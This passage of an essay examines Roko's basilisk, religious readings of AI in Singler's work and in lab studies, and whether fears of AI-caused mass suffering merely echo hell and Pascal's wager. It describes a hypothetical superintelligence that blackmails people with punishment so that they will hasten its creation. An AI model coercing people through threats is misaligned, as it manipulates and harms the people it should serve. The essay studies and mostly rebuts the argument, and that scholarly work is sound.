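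Suppose, however, that each player faces an exact copy of themselves. The copies will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each, and cooperating is better. Causal decision theory, the most popular theory among people who work on the subject, still recommends defecting, because it treats the two choices as independent. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, timeless decision theory, under which two players cooperate if both use the theory and both know that they do.

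Roko noticed that the players need not live at the same time. Suppose Bob does not exist yet, but Alice knows exactly how he will reason. He will do things Alice likes if she leaves him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she doesn't. If she is certain that he will exist one day, his threat already works on her. If Bob followed causal decision theory, he could not threaten her, because he would see no point in punishing a choice she had already made, and Alice would know that.

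Roko then put a benevolent superintelligence in Bob's place. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A benevolent AI would want to exist as soon as possible.
2. Some people alive now can predict how it will reason, so their choices and its choices are linked, as Alice's and Bob's are.
3. If the AI is the kind that punishes people who did not help, those people have a reason to help now.
4. So it may have committed itself to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them.
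5. People who have thought about this argument are in the most danger, because they are best able to predict the AI.

Roko admitted that the punishment would be unjust, but called it the kind of injustice that is "oh-so-very utilitarian". He did not want anyone to obey. Yudkowsky had suggested that an AI should pursue what humanity would want on further reflection, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. Roko concluded that nobody should ever build a powerful AI that pursued this goal as a utilitarian would.

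Later versions of Roko's basilisk are more like hell than the original. Roko's key passage mentions punishment without giving its length. In *Redux*, an explainer on a science blog, the AI makes a perfect simulation of each offender and tortures it for eternity. Anyone comparing the basilisk with damnation therefore needs to specify the version, since people who retold the story may have added the eternal punishment.

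### Why Yudkowsky removed the post

Yudkowsky replied to Roko in an angry comment, partly in capitals, and called him an idiot. He told readers not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only such thinking could give a superintelligence a motive to carry out the threat. He then deleted the post and its discussion, and banned the subject from the site for several years. He said at the time that he did not want to give people nightmares or give distant superintelligences a motive to act, although he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger.

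Yudkowsky later wrote on Reddit that he had been shocked when Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured, immediately published it. He said it had never occurred to him that Roko's own version might be right. He worried that somebody might repair it, and he thought the idea's probability did not matter because "there was no upside" to reading it.

Yudkowsky gave this account years later, after he had been widely mocked, so he had an interest in sounding reasonable. His original comment partly supports it. He wrote in 2010 that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive" to do evil, which is a worry about a type of idea more than an endorsement of one. A reader of *Redux* defended him this way, and its author replied that Yudkowsky either took the basilisk seriously as a hazard or did not. But he could have thought the idea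 hazardous without believing it, just as a chemist could refuse to print a faulty recipe for a poison in case somebody corrected it.

The ban made the basilisk famous. RationalWiki, a site often critical of LessWrong, became the main source on the affair. Its editors inferred from the ban that LessWrong's users believed the argument, and they thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he was criticising them. According to a reply in *Where can I read about the Roko's Basilisk drama?* (2022), RationalWiki then ranked so high on Google that every journalist who wrote about LessWrong mentioned the basilisk. A commenter in *Today's xkcd*, another LessWrong thread, thought Yudkowsky could hardly complain that people learned about it from RationalWiki when he had censored it on his own site. RationalWiki's article, also called *Roko's basilisk*, reports that Yudkowsky later called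 the removal "a huge mistake".

Hardly anything is known about how many people the basilisk distressed. Roko mentioned one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, who had "terrible nightmares" and wished to remain anonymous. *Redux* quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers", without giving a number. Gwern, a long-standing LessWrong user, reported that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously, though people can take an idea seriously without being distressed by it. Yudkowsky later remarked that "nobody has actually been bitten by it", but he meant that nobody had given a future AI a reason to hurt them, and the idea could still have upset people.

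### LessWrong's replies to the argument

Most people on LessWrong who discussed the argument rejected it, according to LessWrong's own article. Their most common objection was that the AI would have no reason to carry out the threat, because once it exists, torturing people for what they did earlier would use up resources and change nothing.

That reply depends on causal decision theory, which Roko had deliberately set aside, so Yudkowsky added replies that don't depend on it. Even under Yudkowsky's own decision theory, two players need very detailed knowledge of each other before they can rely on cooperation. He thought that no human being, himself included, knew enough to be blackmailed by a future AI, even if they were trying to be. An AI would also do best if people believed the threat and it never used any resources to carry it out, so anyone who realizes this has less reason to believe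 the threat.

Another reply is to decide in advance never to give in. If the AI can predict that a person will ignore every threat, it gains nothing by making one. Yudkowsky illustrated a related rule, in a comment about a different problem, with two people dividing $10. He thinks $5 is a fair share. If the other person demands $6 and threatens that otherwise both will get nothing, he agrees with a probability slightly below 5/6. On average the demand then earns slightly less than $6 × 5/6, or $5, which is less than an even split would. According to LessWrong's article, nobody has proved that these decision theories give in to blackmail or fully worked out a theory that is safe from it.

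A commenter in 2019 tried to rescue the basilisk argument by supposing that the AI already exists. Such an AI might kill 100,000 opponents a year if that let it save 600,000 other people. It would gain something from its violence, but it would also be much less like the God of the last judgment, since it would kill people who are in its way now rather than punish them for what they failed to do before it existed.

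### Singler on implicit religion

*Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* (Singler, 2017) treats the episode as implicit religion, the term in religious studies for commitments that work like religion among people who do not call them religious. Singler considers what the thought experiment draws from older religious arguments and how the community reacted, and she also applies the term to expectations of the Singularity as a being with agency. She finds this striking because LessWrong's members want to perfect human rationality and contrast it with religion, which they deride as something for "Goddists".

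Her evidence is mainly online. The references in *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* include a copy of the deleted post, a screenshot of Yudkowsky's first comment, his later remarks on Reddit, press coverage, and two threads from a Reddit forum about the basilisk. These are good sources for what the participants wrote. The two threads are weaker evidence about LessWrong because they date from 2015 and appeared on another site. Their titles, which mention slaying the basilisk and pointing out its flaw, also suggest that the people who started them were arguing against it.

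Singler described her approach in a podcast interview with Christopher Cotter, *Artificial Intelligence and Religion* (Singler and Cotter 2020). Scientists had objected that she had spoken to about five people, and she answered that she looks for small moments in which ideas about AI and religion visibly come together. Such moments can prove that a way of talking exists but cannot show how common it is, because people who post about a frightening idea are not a random sample of those who have read about it.

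She also suggested how atheists could come to tell religious stories. People raised in a Western culture know what its God is supposed to be like, whether or not they believe in him, and they use that picture to fill in what they do not know about AI. This is plausible but hard to test within a single culture, since Roko and the people who rejected his argument presumably grew up with much the same idea of God. Comparing countries would be a better test, and Singler has called for more anthropologists to study the question around the world. She distrusts the usual contrast, in which Westerners fear robots and the Japanese love them because of Shinto or Buddhism. She does not claim to know whether people are bound to repeat these stories.

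She calls the Singularity a being, which makes it sound more like a god than LessWrong's own usage does. The forum's article uses "singularity" for an event, an explosion of intelligence, and "singleton" for the AI that might result. Her point would still hold if she wrote "singleton", since a singleton that rewards and punishes people would certainly have agency.

An atheist can consistently worry that people might build something as powerful as a God. It would be stranger for atheists to obey such a machine before it existed, but LessWrong's article points out that the writers who describe the site's members as believers cite no evidence beyond the ban. Showing that the basilisk worked like a religion for them would require finding people who gave money, changed their plans or kept silent because of it. The anonymous sufferer comes closest, but nobody has published an interview with that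 person.

### How close the basilisk is to Pascal's wager

*Redux* says that the basilisk is basically the deal most religions offer. It does have the same structure as the version of Pascal's wager that includes hell. In both, a person accepts a definite sacrifice now to avoid a terrible but uncertain punishment later. If *q* is the probability of the punishment, *L* the loss and *c* the sacrifice, obeying is the better choice in both when *q* × *L* is greater than *c*.

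Pascal's wager and the basilisk differ over *q*. In Pascal's argument, God's existence doesn't depend on how anyone bets. The basilisk exists only if people build it, so obedience increases the danger, and there would be no danger if everyone refused. Even if the AI comes to exist, *q* should be close to zero for a person it expects never to give in.

Ignorance also protects people from the basilisk. The AI can influence only those who predict its behaviour, so it has no reason to punish someone who never heard of it. Someone persuaded by Roko therefore has a good reason to keep quiet, which is why Yudkowsky accused Roko of breaking his own rules by posting. Pascal thought that everyone has to bet, and his wager gives those it persuades a good reason to tell others, who might gain heaven. Luke's Gospel has a partial precedent for sparing the ignorant, in which a servant who did not know his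 master's will is still beaten, but with fewer blows than one who did. The basilisk spares the ignorant entirely, as ADAN in Lem's "Non Serviam" thought a just god would, but only because hurting them would achieve nothing.

The basilisk differs most from traditional hell in the purpose of its punishment. Augustine defended hell as retribution, whereas Roko's AI punishes people only to influence them, and Roko said they would not deserve it. The objection that the punishment would come too late to influence anyone therefore defeats, or nearly defeats, the argument for the basilisk, but it does not affect Augustine's defense of hell.

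Finally, the two authors draw opposite conclusions. Pascal wanted his readers to wager for God, whereas Roko wanted nobody to build the AI.

These differences weaken the claim that the basilisk descends from the wager but do not rule it out. Roko's post has other easily documented sources in Yudkowsky's decision theory and his proposal for an AI's goals. The idea of a thought that endangers whoever thinks it, which is missing from Pascal, has its own history outside religion. The name "basilisk" comes from David Langford's 1988 science fiction story "BLIT", about an image that destroys the minds of people who see it. Singler's references also include The Game, an internet joke in which anyone who remembers the game has lost it. The rest may have a religious source, because almost everyone has heard of hell, but the best evidence would be Roko's own account of what he had in mind.

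### "Blessed by the algorithm"

Singler later turned to a much friendlier machine god. For *Blessed by the algorithm* (2020), she searched Twitter for the title phrase and found 181 tweets, posted between September 2014 and October 2019. In the first, a user complained that Trident chewing gum's updates would be "blessed by the Algorithm" because the company had money. The most popular came in March 2018 from Keith Coleman, a vice-president at Twitter, who had heard a Lyft driver say that the day had been great and that he had been blessed by the algorithm.

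She sorted the tweets by hand into seven types, some of which overlap.

| Subject of the tweet | Number |
|---|---|
| How well a user's own content did | 31 |
| Good recommendations from a site | 19 |
| Luck in gig work, such as driving for Lyft | 33 |
| No particular subject | 54 |
| Explicitly religious wording | 15 |
| Complaints | 7 |
| Science fiction | 3 |
| More than one of these | 19 |

All 181 tweets use the word "blessed", but only 26 (about 14 per cent) have further religious content, such as altars or prayers, even counting the mixed tweets. Many of the tweets with no particular subject are clearer in context, since 32 of the 54 replied to somebody else's tweet about content or recommendations.

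Singler asks how people think they can win the algorithm's favour. Some Twitter users recommend prayer or virtue, others attribute its favour to money, luck or being chosen, and one suggests a deal with the devil. She notes that most of these are familiar ways of approaching a god. Her best evidence that such talk is more than a figure of speech comes from the gig workers, because an algorithm they cannot inspect helps to decide what they earn. Even so, a worker could talk the same way about an unpredictable human boss. The driver's remark is also second-hand, and nobody asked him what he meant.

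Several users wrote of "algorithm gods" in the plural. Singler links this to their knowledge that different sites run different algorithms, and suggests that the technology encouraged people to depart from their culture's single God. This complicates her idea that Westerners apply a ready-made picture of one God to AI.

The tweets contain little fear. Singler also searched for "cursed by the algorithm" and found seven tweets from the same period. If people imagined a mind behind a machine mainly because of misfortune, curses should be more common. The comparison is rough, because "blessed" is an ordinary word for "lucky", and unlucky users may have complained in other words. Singler lists Ellison's story among her references, but few of these users seem to have had anything like AM in mind.

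She does not claim that the phrase is common or that its use is growing. She told Cotter that three of the tweets were about her own talks. She argues more broadly that jokes can turn into something more serious. She had earlier studied people who entered "Jedi" as their religion in the British censuses of 2001 and 2011. Some did so in parody, but the more people talked about Jediism, the more legitimate it seemed. The 181 tweets cannot show whether the same is happening with algorithms, because that would require following the same people over time.

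In a published reply, *Comment by Evolvi to Singler*, Giulia Evolvi (2023) connects Singler's article with a wider debate about whether modern societies have lost their sense of enchantment. She reads the article as support for the view that religious metaphors show they have not. The tweets are weak evidence for that view, since an atheist can call a good playlist a blessing.

Singler also disagrees with Randall Reed, a scholar who thinks superintelligent AI might really acquire godlike power and so become dangerous. She replies that such scenarios are largely products of an apocalyptic culture, citing Geraci's thesis. The tweets could not settle this dispute because hardly any of them are about superintelligence.

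Singler looks at the Turing Church, a transhumanist group that Giulio Prisco helped to found, as an example of people knowingly combining AI with religion. Prisco hopes that humanity's descendants will join godlike beings among the stars and resurrect the dead. His two models of God are a Natural God, which emerges from intelligent life within the universe, and a "Sysop", or systems operator, who runs our world as a simulation. The group's members use religious language deliberately, and Prisco writes of wanting to "hack religion", so the label "implicit" is unnecessary.

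The idea of a Sysop goes back to Yudkowsky's early writings. Another futurist, Mitchell Howe, refused to call it a god. He wrote that a Sysop would not expect worship or demand any way of life, that it would take orders from mortals and could not claim to have created the universe, and that it might never exist. His reply shows that at least one person in these circles had considered the comparison and could say where it failed. An outside observer might still read his denial as a sign that he saw the likeness, but would need other evidence to support that reading.

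### Gods and robots in the laboratory

Experiments can detect associations that people do not express or would deny. In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) asked whether people's ideas of AI and robots are closer to their ideas of gods or to their ideas of humans and animals. They draw on Geraci's suggestion that AI, like gods, both frightens and attracts people. They also cite the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner, who point out that a god might use its power either for people or against them.

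In the first study, 76 psychology students at a French university (63 women, average age 19) answered an online survey. They rated divine entities, AI, robots, humans and animals on questions adapted from a scale that measures attitudes towards God. Six questions were positive, such as whether one could trust the entity to give protection and care. Four measured disappointment and anger, including whether one could see the entity as bad. They answered on a scale from 1 to 7, and the consistency of answers within each set of questions was moderate to good (α between 0.66 and 0.90).

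Spatola and Urbanska then used hierarchical clustering, a method that first groups the things with the most similar ratings and then joins the groups step by step. It grouped AI, robots and divine entities as similar and tended to group humans with animals. The researchers had expected robots to be fairly close to humans, because robots have bodies and people readily treat them as human.

This shows that the students rated gods and machines similarly, but their reasons may have differed. A student who does not believe in God and has never encountered a robot might trust neither and be angry with neither. The questions were also originally about God, and a survey about usefulness or price might well have found that students rated robots like washing machines. All the students rated their own knowledge of AI and robots as low, so the result is weak evidence about people who work on AI or discuss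 it every day, as LessWrong's members do.

The second study avoids some of these problems because it did not ask for opinions. Participants saw strings of letters and had to decide whether each was a real word. Just before each string, the researchers briefly showed a masked word, which people barely notice. This word referred to gods, to artificial entities, or to humans and animals, or was a neutral control. After words for gods, participants recognised religious words faster than neutral ones, as expected, and they did the same after words for AI and robots.

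Spatola and Urbanska conclude that people make sense of unfamiliar machines by drawing on something they already know, in this case gods. Their result supports a link in memory between the two ideas, but it cannot show that one came from the other, because a link would speed up recognition however it had formed. They also say that most people learn about robots from films and television. Participants might therefore have picked up the association from films in which machines act like gods, without ever reasoning from God to AI.

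Neither study measured worship or fear of punishment. A faster response to religious words also does not show whether people have a kind god or a cruel one in mind. To find out whether suffering makes people see a machine as a tormentor, researchers would have to vary the harm. For example, they could describe the same accident with and without a human culprit and ask participants whether the machine meant to cause it.

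Both studies also date from a time when, as Spatola and Urbanska wrote, most people had little direct contact with such technology. Students who use a chatbot for their coursework may have formed associations that are more ordinary, or stranger. Direct replications are hard to find, even among work from 2025 and 2026.

The most closely related experiments are about how people come to see robots as living or thinking. *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks* distinguishes three tendencies. People may humanise a robot, explain its behaviour by attributing a mind to it, or feel that it has something in common with other living beings. The paper calls the last tendency "spiritualism", although it is very different from belief in a god. In the first of two experiments, the tendencies were separate but correlated. In the second, spiritualism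 overlapped so much with attributing a mind that its own effect on how human the robot seemed faded away. Some seemingly spiritual responses to robots may therefore be the everyday habit of explaining behaviour by assuming a mind behind it.

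## Whether the resemblance to damnation undermines the concern

People who say that suffering risks sound like hell usually mean it as an objection. They may mean that the fear came from religion and has no other basis, that earlier prophets of doom were wrong, or that worrying about such risks repeats Pascal's wager. A milder objection is that pictures of torment make people look for the wrong kind of danger. Sampson argues instead that secular people who worry about unlikely catastrophes should also worry about hell.

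### The debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief is unjustified because what caused it has no connection with whether it is true. Against suffering risks, it could go like this:

1. People fear that machines will cause vast suffering because they grew up with stories of damnation.
2. Those stories spread for reasons that have no connection with what future machines will do.
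3. A belief with causes like that is unjustified unless the believer has other evidence for it.
4. People who fear vast machine-caused suffering have no other evidence.
5. Therefore their fear is unjustified.

A common reply is that rejecting the concern because it resembles damnation commits the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure after dreaming of a snake seizing its own tail. Benzene molecules are rings, even though the dream was not evidence that they are.

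The charge is fair against a critic who concludes that the fear is false, but a careful critic concludes only that nobody has a good reason for it. Kekulé would also have been unjustified in believing in the benzene ring if his dream had been his only reason. He needed chemical evidence, and people who worry about suffering risks likewise need evidence that does not come from stories about hell.

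Some evidence for the concern does not depend on religious belief. Factory farms cause a great deal of suffering, although the people who run them need not hate animals. This evidence may be weak, since it concerns suffering on a much smaller scale. But a critic who objects on those grounds is arguing about farming and technology, so the religious origin of the fear no longer matters.

The fear's resemblance to stories of damnation also doesn't show that those stories caused it. If religious origins did count against beliefs about the future, they would count equally against confidence that everything will turn out well. Effective Altruism for Christians says that the hope common among longtermists "did not spring up out of a philosophical vacuum".

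### A worked example

Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, gives a way to calculate how much a successful debunking would change. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose someone thinks a suffering risk has a 2 per cent chance of being real before hearing what anyone else thinks, and then learns that many thoughtful people fear it. On the initial estimate, the risk is real in 20 of every 1,000 possible worlds that look like ours to this person.

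If people simply inherit the fear from stories of hell, they are equally likely to express it whether or not the risk is real, so their expressing it doesn't change the probability of the risk. For example, if the risk is real in 20 of 1,000 possible worlds, and people express the fear in 60 per cent of worlds of each kind, they express it in 12 worlds with the risk and 588 without it. The risk is real in 12 of those 600 worlds, which is still 2 per cent.

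If the fear partly reflects evidence, people might express it in 60 per cent of the worlds where the risk is real and 40 per cent of the others. If the risk is real in 20 of 1,000 worlds, people would express the fear in 12 worlds with the risk and 392 without it. The risk would then be real in 12 of the 404 worlds where people express the fear, or about 3 per cent. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the testimony favours the risk, is 60 divided by 40, or 1.5.

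| Chance that people express the fear if the risk is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1 | 2% |
| 60% | 40% | 1.5 | about 3% |
| 60% | 80% | 0.75 | about 1.5% |

A successful debunking shows that people are equally likely to express the fear whether or not there is anything to be afraid of. This moves a person from the second row to the first, which lowers the probability from 3 per cent to 2 per cent. To lower it further, the critic would have to show that people are more likely to express the fear when there is nothing to be afraid of, as in the last row.

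The critic would do better to ask where the original 2 per cent came from. A person who chose it because a machine hell was easy to imagine may have been relying on stories of damnation from the start. That person should work out a new figure from other evidence, such as how often people have built industries on suffering and whether artificial minds could suffer. The new figure might be higher or lower than 2 per cent.

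### Löwith and Blumenberg on religious ancestry

German philosophers long debated whether an idea's religious origins discredit it, though their example was progress, not damnation. In *Meaning in History* (1949), Karl Löwith pointed out that ancient Greek and Roman writers mostly saw history as a cycle in which cities grow, mature and decline. Judaism and Christianity introduced a single history running from creation to a last judgment. Löwith argued that modern philosophers of history, from Voltaire to Marx, kept this pattern but replaced God's plan with human progress. In his view, the modern mind "sees with one eye of faith and the other of reason", and therefore sees badly.

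Many German scholars accepted this until Hans Blumenberg attacked the whole method in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983; first published in German in 1966). He objected to claims of the form "B is the secularized A", not to the claim that society has become less religious. Such claims had become easy to make, and writers had described the work ethic as secularized monasticism and the university examination as a secularized Last Judgment. Blumenberg did not think these examples refuted the method, but he wanted to know what anyone who used it had to prove.

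Blumenberg took his standard of proof from the literal secularization of church property, in which a state seizes land from a monastery. A historian of ideas who claims that an idea was secularized should be able to say what was taken, show that it originally belonged to Christianity, and show that someone else removed it. AM's burning bush does well on a similar test, with scripture as the owner instead of Christianity, because the bush comes from Exodus and Ellison turned it to a hostile use. Incidental suffering risks, in which suffering is a by-product of some other goal, do badly because they lack the judge, the guilt and the eternity of hell, and because Christianity never owned the idea that the future might contain a great deal of pain.

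Blumenberg also gave two reasons to doubt that the idea of progress came from Christian hopes about the end of the world. Christians expected God to break into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect what they can already see happening to continue. By the time the idea of progress appeared, most Christians also no longer looked forward to the end, which had become "an aggregate of terror and dread". He thought the idea came from experience instead. Astronomers had seen their measurements improve over the generations, and writers had begun to doubt that ancient literature was the permanent standard of perfection.

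Only the difference between the two kinds of expectation helps people who worry about suffering risks, since they too start from things that already happen, such as factory farming. The point about dread helps their critics, because a fearful forecast more plausibly comes from fearful Christianity than a hopeful one does.

Löwith replied to Blumenberg in a 1968 review. He said that secularizing an expectation means moving it from outside the world into history, so he could hardly object when someone pointed out that this had happened. He also thought words like "legitimate" apply to the ownership of property but not to the way one age develops out of another. Torbidoni (2020) uses this reply to defend Löwith in *Secularization, a valid category?*, and concludes that Blumenberg attacked a position Löwith did not hold. Löwith's argument needed only an expectation of future fulfilment that continued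 in an altered form, not a fixed piece of Christian property that passed unchanged into modern thought. Detlaf defends him against the same charge in *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique*.

Neither side gives the debunker much help. If Blumenberg is right, a resemblance does not establish that one idea came from another. If Torbidoni is right, Löwith showed where the idea of progress came from but did not call it illegitimate on that ground. Löwith did criticise the idea, but because he thought that human nature stays the same and that history will not rid the world of evil. Anyone who agrees has less reason to expect that their descendants will be too kind to build anything cruel.

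Blumenberg offers a subtler warning in his account of "reoccupation". Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole means and how it ends. Modern thinkers who no longer accepted the Christian answer still felt obliged to give one, so they stretched the modest idea that things can improve into a law that they must. Forecasters of suffering could make the same mistake. Someone who announces that history is heading for universal torment is answering the old question about how everything ends, and needs far more evidence than someone who says only that some future industry might use minds that suffer.

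Even then, the warning is about how an answer came to be exaggerated, and the question may still be a good one. Robert Wallace, who translated Blumenberg's book, notes in his introduction that a defender of traditional metaphysics could say that how a question arose has nothing to do with whether it deserves our attention. He thinks Blumenberg would not forbid anyone to ask such a question, but would want them to know when and why people first asked it.

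### Failed prophecies

A critic can leave origins aside and simply point to the record. Geraci does this with Moravec and Kurzweil when he notes that no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. Against suffering risks, the argument would be:

1. Every prophecy that the world was about to end in judgment has failed so far.
2. Forecasts of vast machine-caused suffering are prophecies of the same kind.
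3. Therefore they will probably fail too.

Christianity provides an early example. According to Blumenberg, the first Christians expected the final events within their own generation, leaving no time to put their affairs in order before repenting. When the world went on as usual, believers revised the prediction so that its failure no longer counted against it. Paul and John taught that the events most important for salvation had already happened, and before long the Church was praying for the end to come later.

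People who warn of suffering risks rarely give a date, so they can't be proved wrong when a date passes, as a prophet can. This makes their claims more cautious but also harder to test, because even after a thousand years in which nothing terrible happened, they could still say that it might.

Forecasters call a set of similar past cases a reference class. A simple rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace puts the chance that a prediction will come true at (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), where *s* out of *n* similar past predictions came true. The table applies the rule to three classes, again with invented numbers.

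| Reference class | Cases | Cases of serious harm | Estimate | Estimate if only astronomical suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious prophecies of the end | 200 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Warnings about new technologies | 20 | 6 | 32% | 5% |
| Industries that used beings who could not refuse | 10 | 5 | 50% | 8% |

The estimates depend almost entirely on the choice of class. In the last column, every class has a record of zero because no suffering so far has been on that scale. The estimates there differ only because the classes contain different numbers of cases, and those numbers depend more on how someone drew up the lists than on what is likely to happen.

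The best reason for leaving suffering risks out of the first class is that writers on these risks describe how the suffering might come about, whereas prophets usually appealed to revelation. But people who rely on method can be wrong too. Blumenberg mentions that Descartes seriously expected to complete physics, medicine and ethics within his lifetime. Warnings that begin in fiction have a mixed record. In *The World Set Free* (1914), H. G. Wells imagined a war in which atomic bombs destroy hundreds of cities. Atomic bombs were developed three decades later, but no such war has happened.

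A fairer comparison might be with long-range forecasts of any kind. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2022) examines the objection that our effects on the far future may be nearly impossible to predict. If so, the expected value of what people do now may depend mainly on its nearer consequences, however important the far future is. This objection is stronger than the comparison with prophets because it doesn't depend on whether a forecast sounds religious. It also counts against confident predictions that there will be no vast suffering.

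People can only look back on predictions of human extinction that failed, because nobody would be left to record one that came true. The record of failure therefore reveals little about how great the danger was. This problem is much smaller for suffering risks, because the victims would still exist, although they might be unable to record what happened.

### Tiny probabilities and many gods

The Pascalian objection grants that vast suffering is possible but denies that this is a good reason to act:

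1. The chance of vast suffering is tiny.
2. People think it worth acting on only because the harm would be so enormous.
3. Anyone who reasons like that would also have to give Pascal's mugger the wallet.
4. Nobody should give the mugger the wallet.
5. Therefore this is not a good reason to act.

Philosophers call the principle behind such reasoning fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse, and for any good outcome, a tiny chance of some enormous good is better. He examines two recent arguments for this view and finds neither persuasive. These arguments therefore don't oblige anyone to accept fanaticism, but people who reject it still have to decide which probabilities are too small to matter.

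A second difficulty is the many-gods objection, that a bet on one god may offend another. Even within one religion, people can disagree about which bet is safest. Smilansky, in *Reversing Pascal*, suggests that religious sinners are more deceitful than secular ones because they also pretend to live by their faith. A moral God would mind that, so the safest bet is a secular life. Lebens and Statman (2023), in *Religion, hypocrisy, and betting on secularity*, reply that someone who lives a secular life only to please God is a hypocrite too. By Smilansky's reasoning, that person should sincerely try to serve God, which reverses the wager again. They also object that the God of Judaism, Christianity and Islam cares about worship as well as morality.

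The best bet depends on what we assume God wants, which nobody can observe. People can also invent a god with higher stakes. A commenter on Sampson's summary of his paper imagined a religion in which an infinite number of people go to hell in place of each sinner and feel more pain than a normal person could. If the size of the stakes decided which god to bet on, people should already have converted to this religion.

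Work on suffering risks could also backfire. A safeguard that keeps an AI under human control might let a cruel government use it, and a blackmailer might learn what to threaten from publicity about suffering machines. But the chances of harm and benefit cancel out only if nobody has any evidence about which is more likely. People know far more about governments and blackmailers than about the preferences of rival gods, so they can at least look for such evidence.

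The Center for Reducing Suffering denies that the chance of vast suffering is tiny, partly because such suffering could arise in several separate ways. Even if digital minds are impossible, the dangers from industrial farming and authoritarian governments would remain.

Having many routes doesn't by itself make a risk large. A thousand independent routes with a chance of one in a billion each add up to about one in a million. The Center for Reducing Suffering has a stronger point when it says that the causes are familiar, since cruelty and indifference already exist, but they have never produced suffering on an astronomical scale. Suffering on that scale would also require a much larger population, probably in space or in computers, and the failure of every later attempt to stop it. The organisation admits that it cannot calculate a precise probability. Its argument is a good reason not to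 call the chance negligible without investigating it, but it does not show that the chance is 1 per cent rather than one in a million.

The value of acting also depends on how much difference the action makes. If the risk is 1 per cent and one person's career would reduce it by a billionth of a percentage point, that person is relying on a tiny probability even though the risk is not tiny. Voters are in a similar position, because one vote almost never decides an election, yet few people call voting Pascalian. A million people doing the same work might achieve something noticeable. But the comparison assumes that the work helps, and for suffering risks that is much harder to check than a vote count.

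The Center for Reducing Suffering wants suffering risks to have "proportional moral weight" alongside other concerns, and it recommends institutions that could prevent cruel practices from becoming permanent. Neither position requires the unlimited sacrifice that Pascal's reasoning would justify, so a person could agree to both without accepting fanaticism.

### Sampson's dilemma

Sampson's argument that secular longtermists should take hell seriously has roughly these steps:

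1. Hell for trillions of people would be at least as bad as any catastrophe that secular longtermists try to prevent.
2. It is about as probable as several of those catastrophes.
3. Secular longtermists choose their causes by how bad and how probable each catastrophe is.
4. Therefore they should either adopt the prevention of hell as a cause or drop every cause whose expected value is no higher.

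His first step relies mainly on hell being eternal. The total suffering in any catastrophe within a finite universe is finite. After a thousand years in hell, a trillion people would have suffered a total of a million billion person-years, with no prospect of release.

Sampson starts with Toby Ord's estimates of the probability of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which are 1 in 10 from unaligned AI, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 1,000,000 from an asteroid or comet. For the probability of hell, he cites arguments for God's existence, reports of religious experience, and the 57 per cent of people who are Christians or Muslims. In a 2020 survey, 18.83 per cent of professional philosophers accepted theism or leaned towards it. Sampson reasons that if a third of those theists believe in hell, then so do about 6 per cent of professional philosophers, whom he considers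 some of the most sceptical people on Earth.

The argument is weakest where it infers how probable hell is from how many people believe in it. Another of Sampson's readers noticed that even if philosophers are sceptical on average, the 6 per cent who believe in hell may not be sceptical. More than three quarters of philosophers of religion are theists, but many of them may have chosen the subject because they already believed. An argument for God also doesn't automatically support hell, since universalists believe in God too. A debunker could add that people might believe in hell equally often whether or not it exists, in which case the number of believers wouldn't change its probability. Believers would answer that God revealed it, so the belief is connected to the truth.

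Sampson thinks that nobody can justifiably be almost certain that hell does not exist, though he does not claim that it is likely. He asks where else philosophers would claim such certainty against a widely held view. Someone might answer that they give very low odds to many philosophical claims. But anyone who puts the chance of hell at one in a trillion should be able to say why it is not one in a million, especially if they complain when others dismiss suffering risks without an estimate.

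Sampson answers the many-gods objection by arguing that nobody would be indifferent between a lottery ticket with a 1 in 10,000 chance of infinite bliss and one with a 1 in 3 chance. He concludes that people should devote resources to religions in proportion to their probability. The lottery does not support this, because a person who could have only one ticket would take the better one, not a share of each. Unlike lottery tickets, missionaries can also interfere with each other, because if some religions damn the followers of others, a convert may be safer according to one religion and in greater danger according to its rival.

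Sampson's dilemma compares the value of reducing each risk, and that value depends on more than the size of the risk. People can check whether a vaccine works or a treaty has removed missiles, but they have no agreed way to check whether a missionary has saved anybody from hell. A secular longtermist could therefore accept that hell is as bad and as probable as Sampson says, and still deny that money spent on missionaries does as much good as money spent on vaccines or treaties.

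Sampson could reply that when the loss is infinite, even a minute chance of reducing it outweighs every finite benefit. This is fanaticism, and philosophers disagree about whether to accept it. Nick Bostrom concludes from Pascal's mugging that one may ignore vanishingly small probabilities, while Hilary Greaves concludes that one should pay the mugger. Sampson insists only that people treat hell and secular catastrophes alike, whichever view they take. This is his best point, and it applies to anyone who multiplies tiny probabilities by huge numbers for machines but refuses to do so for God. It does not apply to someone who thinks that suffering risks are moderately probable and that there are practical ways to reduce them.

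Critics of the concern about suffering risks might reverse the dilemma. Most secular people will not pay for missionaries, so perhaps they should not pay for research on suffering risks either. That follows only if the two have a similar expected value, which is the point in dispute.

Belief in hell is a poor guide to whether someone will care about dangerous machines, because believers disagree about what hell implies for other risks. *Existential risk from a Thomist Christian perspective* argues that Christian morality largely agrees with effective altruists that reducing existential risks is important. *Christians and effective altruism*, a blog post, points out that Christians already know how humanity will end, and that for them this end begins a world of infinite goodness. Both could be right, since people who trust God with the end of the world may still have a duty not to bring it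 about themselves.

### Whether the imagery misleads people

Critics of the imagery could argue as follows:

1. Stories of hell and of AM encourage people to imagine a malicious tormentor.
2. Much of the danger may come from people or machines that are merely indifferent.
3. People give most attention to the dangers that they can picture.
4. Therefore such stories may draw attention away from a large part of the danger.

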